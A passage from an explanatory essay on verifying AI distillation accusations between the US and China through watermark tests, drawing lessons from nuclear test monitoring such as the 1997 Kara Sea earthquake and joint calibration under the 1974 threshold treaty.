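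Earthquakes are the main source of false alarms in monitoring for nuclear tests. Seismologists can usually tell them from explosions by their depth and by the relative strength of different kinds of waves. In August 1997, US officials suspected a nuclear test near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Using recordings from several countries, seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site, and concluded it was an earthquake. They could correct the mistake because they didn't have to rely on the accuser's recordings alone. A scientist rechecking a watermark test would depend on a key and marked text supplied by the accuser's company, so it matters that neutral parties help draw the key and store dated samples of the teacher model's answers.

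Even good measurements can need calibration that both sides accept. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. During the 1980s the US government repeatedly said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. But the size of the seismic waves depends on the local rock as well as on the explosion, and a formula based on tests in Nevada overestimated the size of explosions at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site.

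AI developers could run a cheaper version of that experiment. Each side would train a set of student models on known amounts of marked text, including none, and the other side would test them without knowing how much each had seen. The results would show how often the test flagged clean models and how often it missed models trained on marked text. Confirming a false-positive rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models, so most of them would have to be small. The two sides could still dispute whether the results applied to large commercial models, just as there was dispute over whether the formula from Nevada applied in Kazakhstan.

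### What the governments would still dispute

A jointly calibrated test would clearly improve on the current exchange of accusations and denials. Both governments could check the same number, and third countries wouldn't have to choose whom to believe. The test could also support a narrower claim than the one in the agencies' advisory, such as that one version of a model carries a trace of Claude's key and an earlier version doesn't.

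Chinese officials could still object that American companies might manipulate the tests, since they hold the teacher models, the logs and, until disclosure, the keys. The officials could also suggest that someone had planted marked text in a public dataset to frame a Chinese developer, which an intelligence service could do. A neutral examiner and a jointly generated key would address the first objection but not the second.

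The objections might be easier to overcome if both countries could use the tests. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, July 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. If Chinese companies marked the text from their own services, they could use the same test to look for American models trained on that text. Each side would then need to protect its own developers from false positives.

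No test can resolve the disagreement over whether distillation is wrong. In its February post, Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and objects to how the three companies obtained Claude's answers. Remler and Hayum define adversarial distillation as large-scale, unauthorised extraction that helps develop models for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. Under that definition, a company in an allied country could break the same terms of service in the same way without committing adversarial distillation.

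In Chengdu, the Chinese officials reportedly left open the possibility of acting against theft of intellectual property. To use that opening, the United States would have to persuade them that a particular company had trained on an American model's text and that this was theft. A watermark test could help establish the training, but the two governments would still need to agree on what counts as theft.
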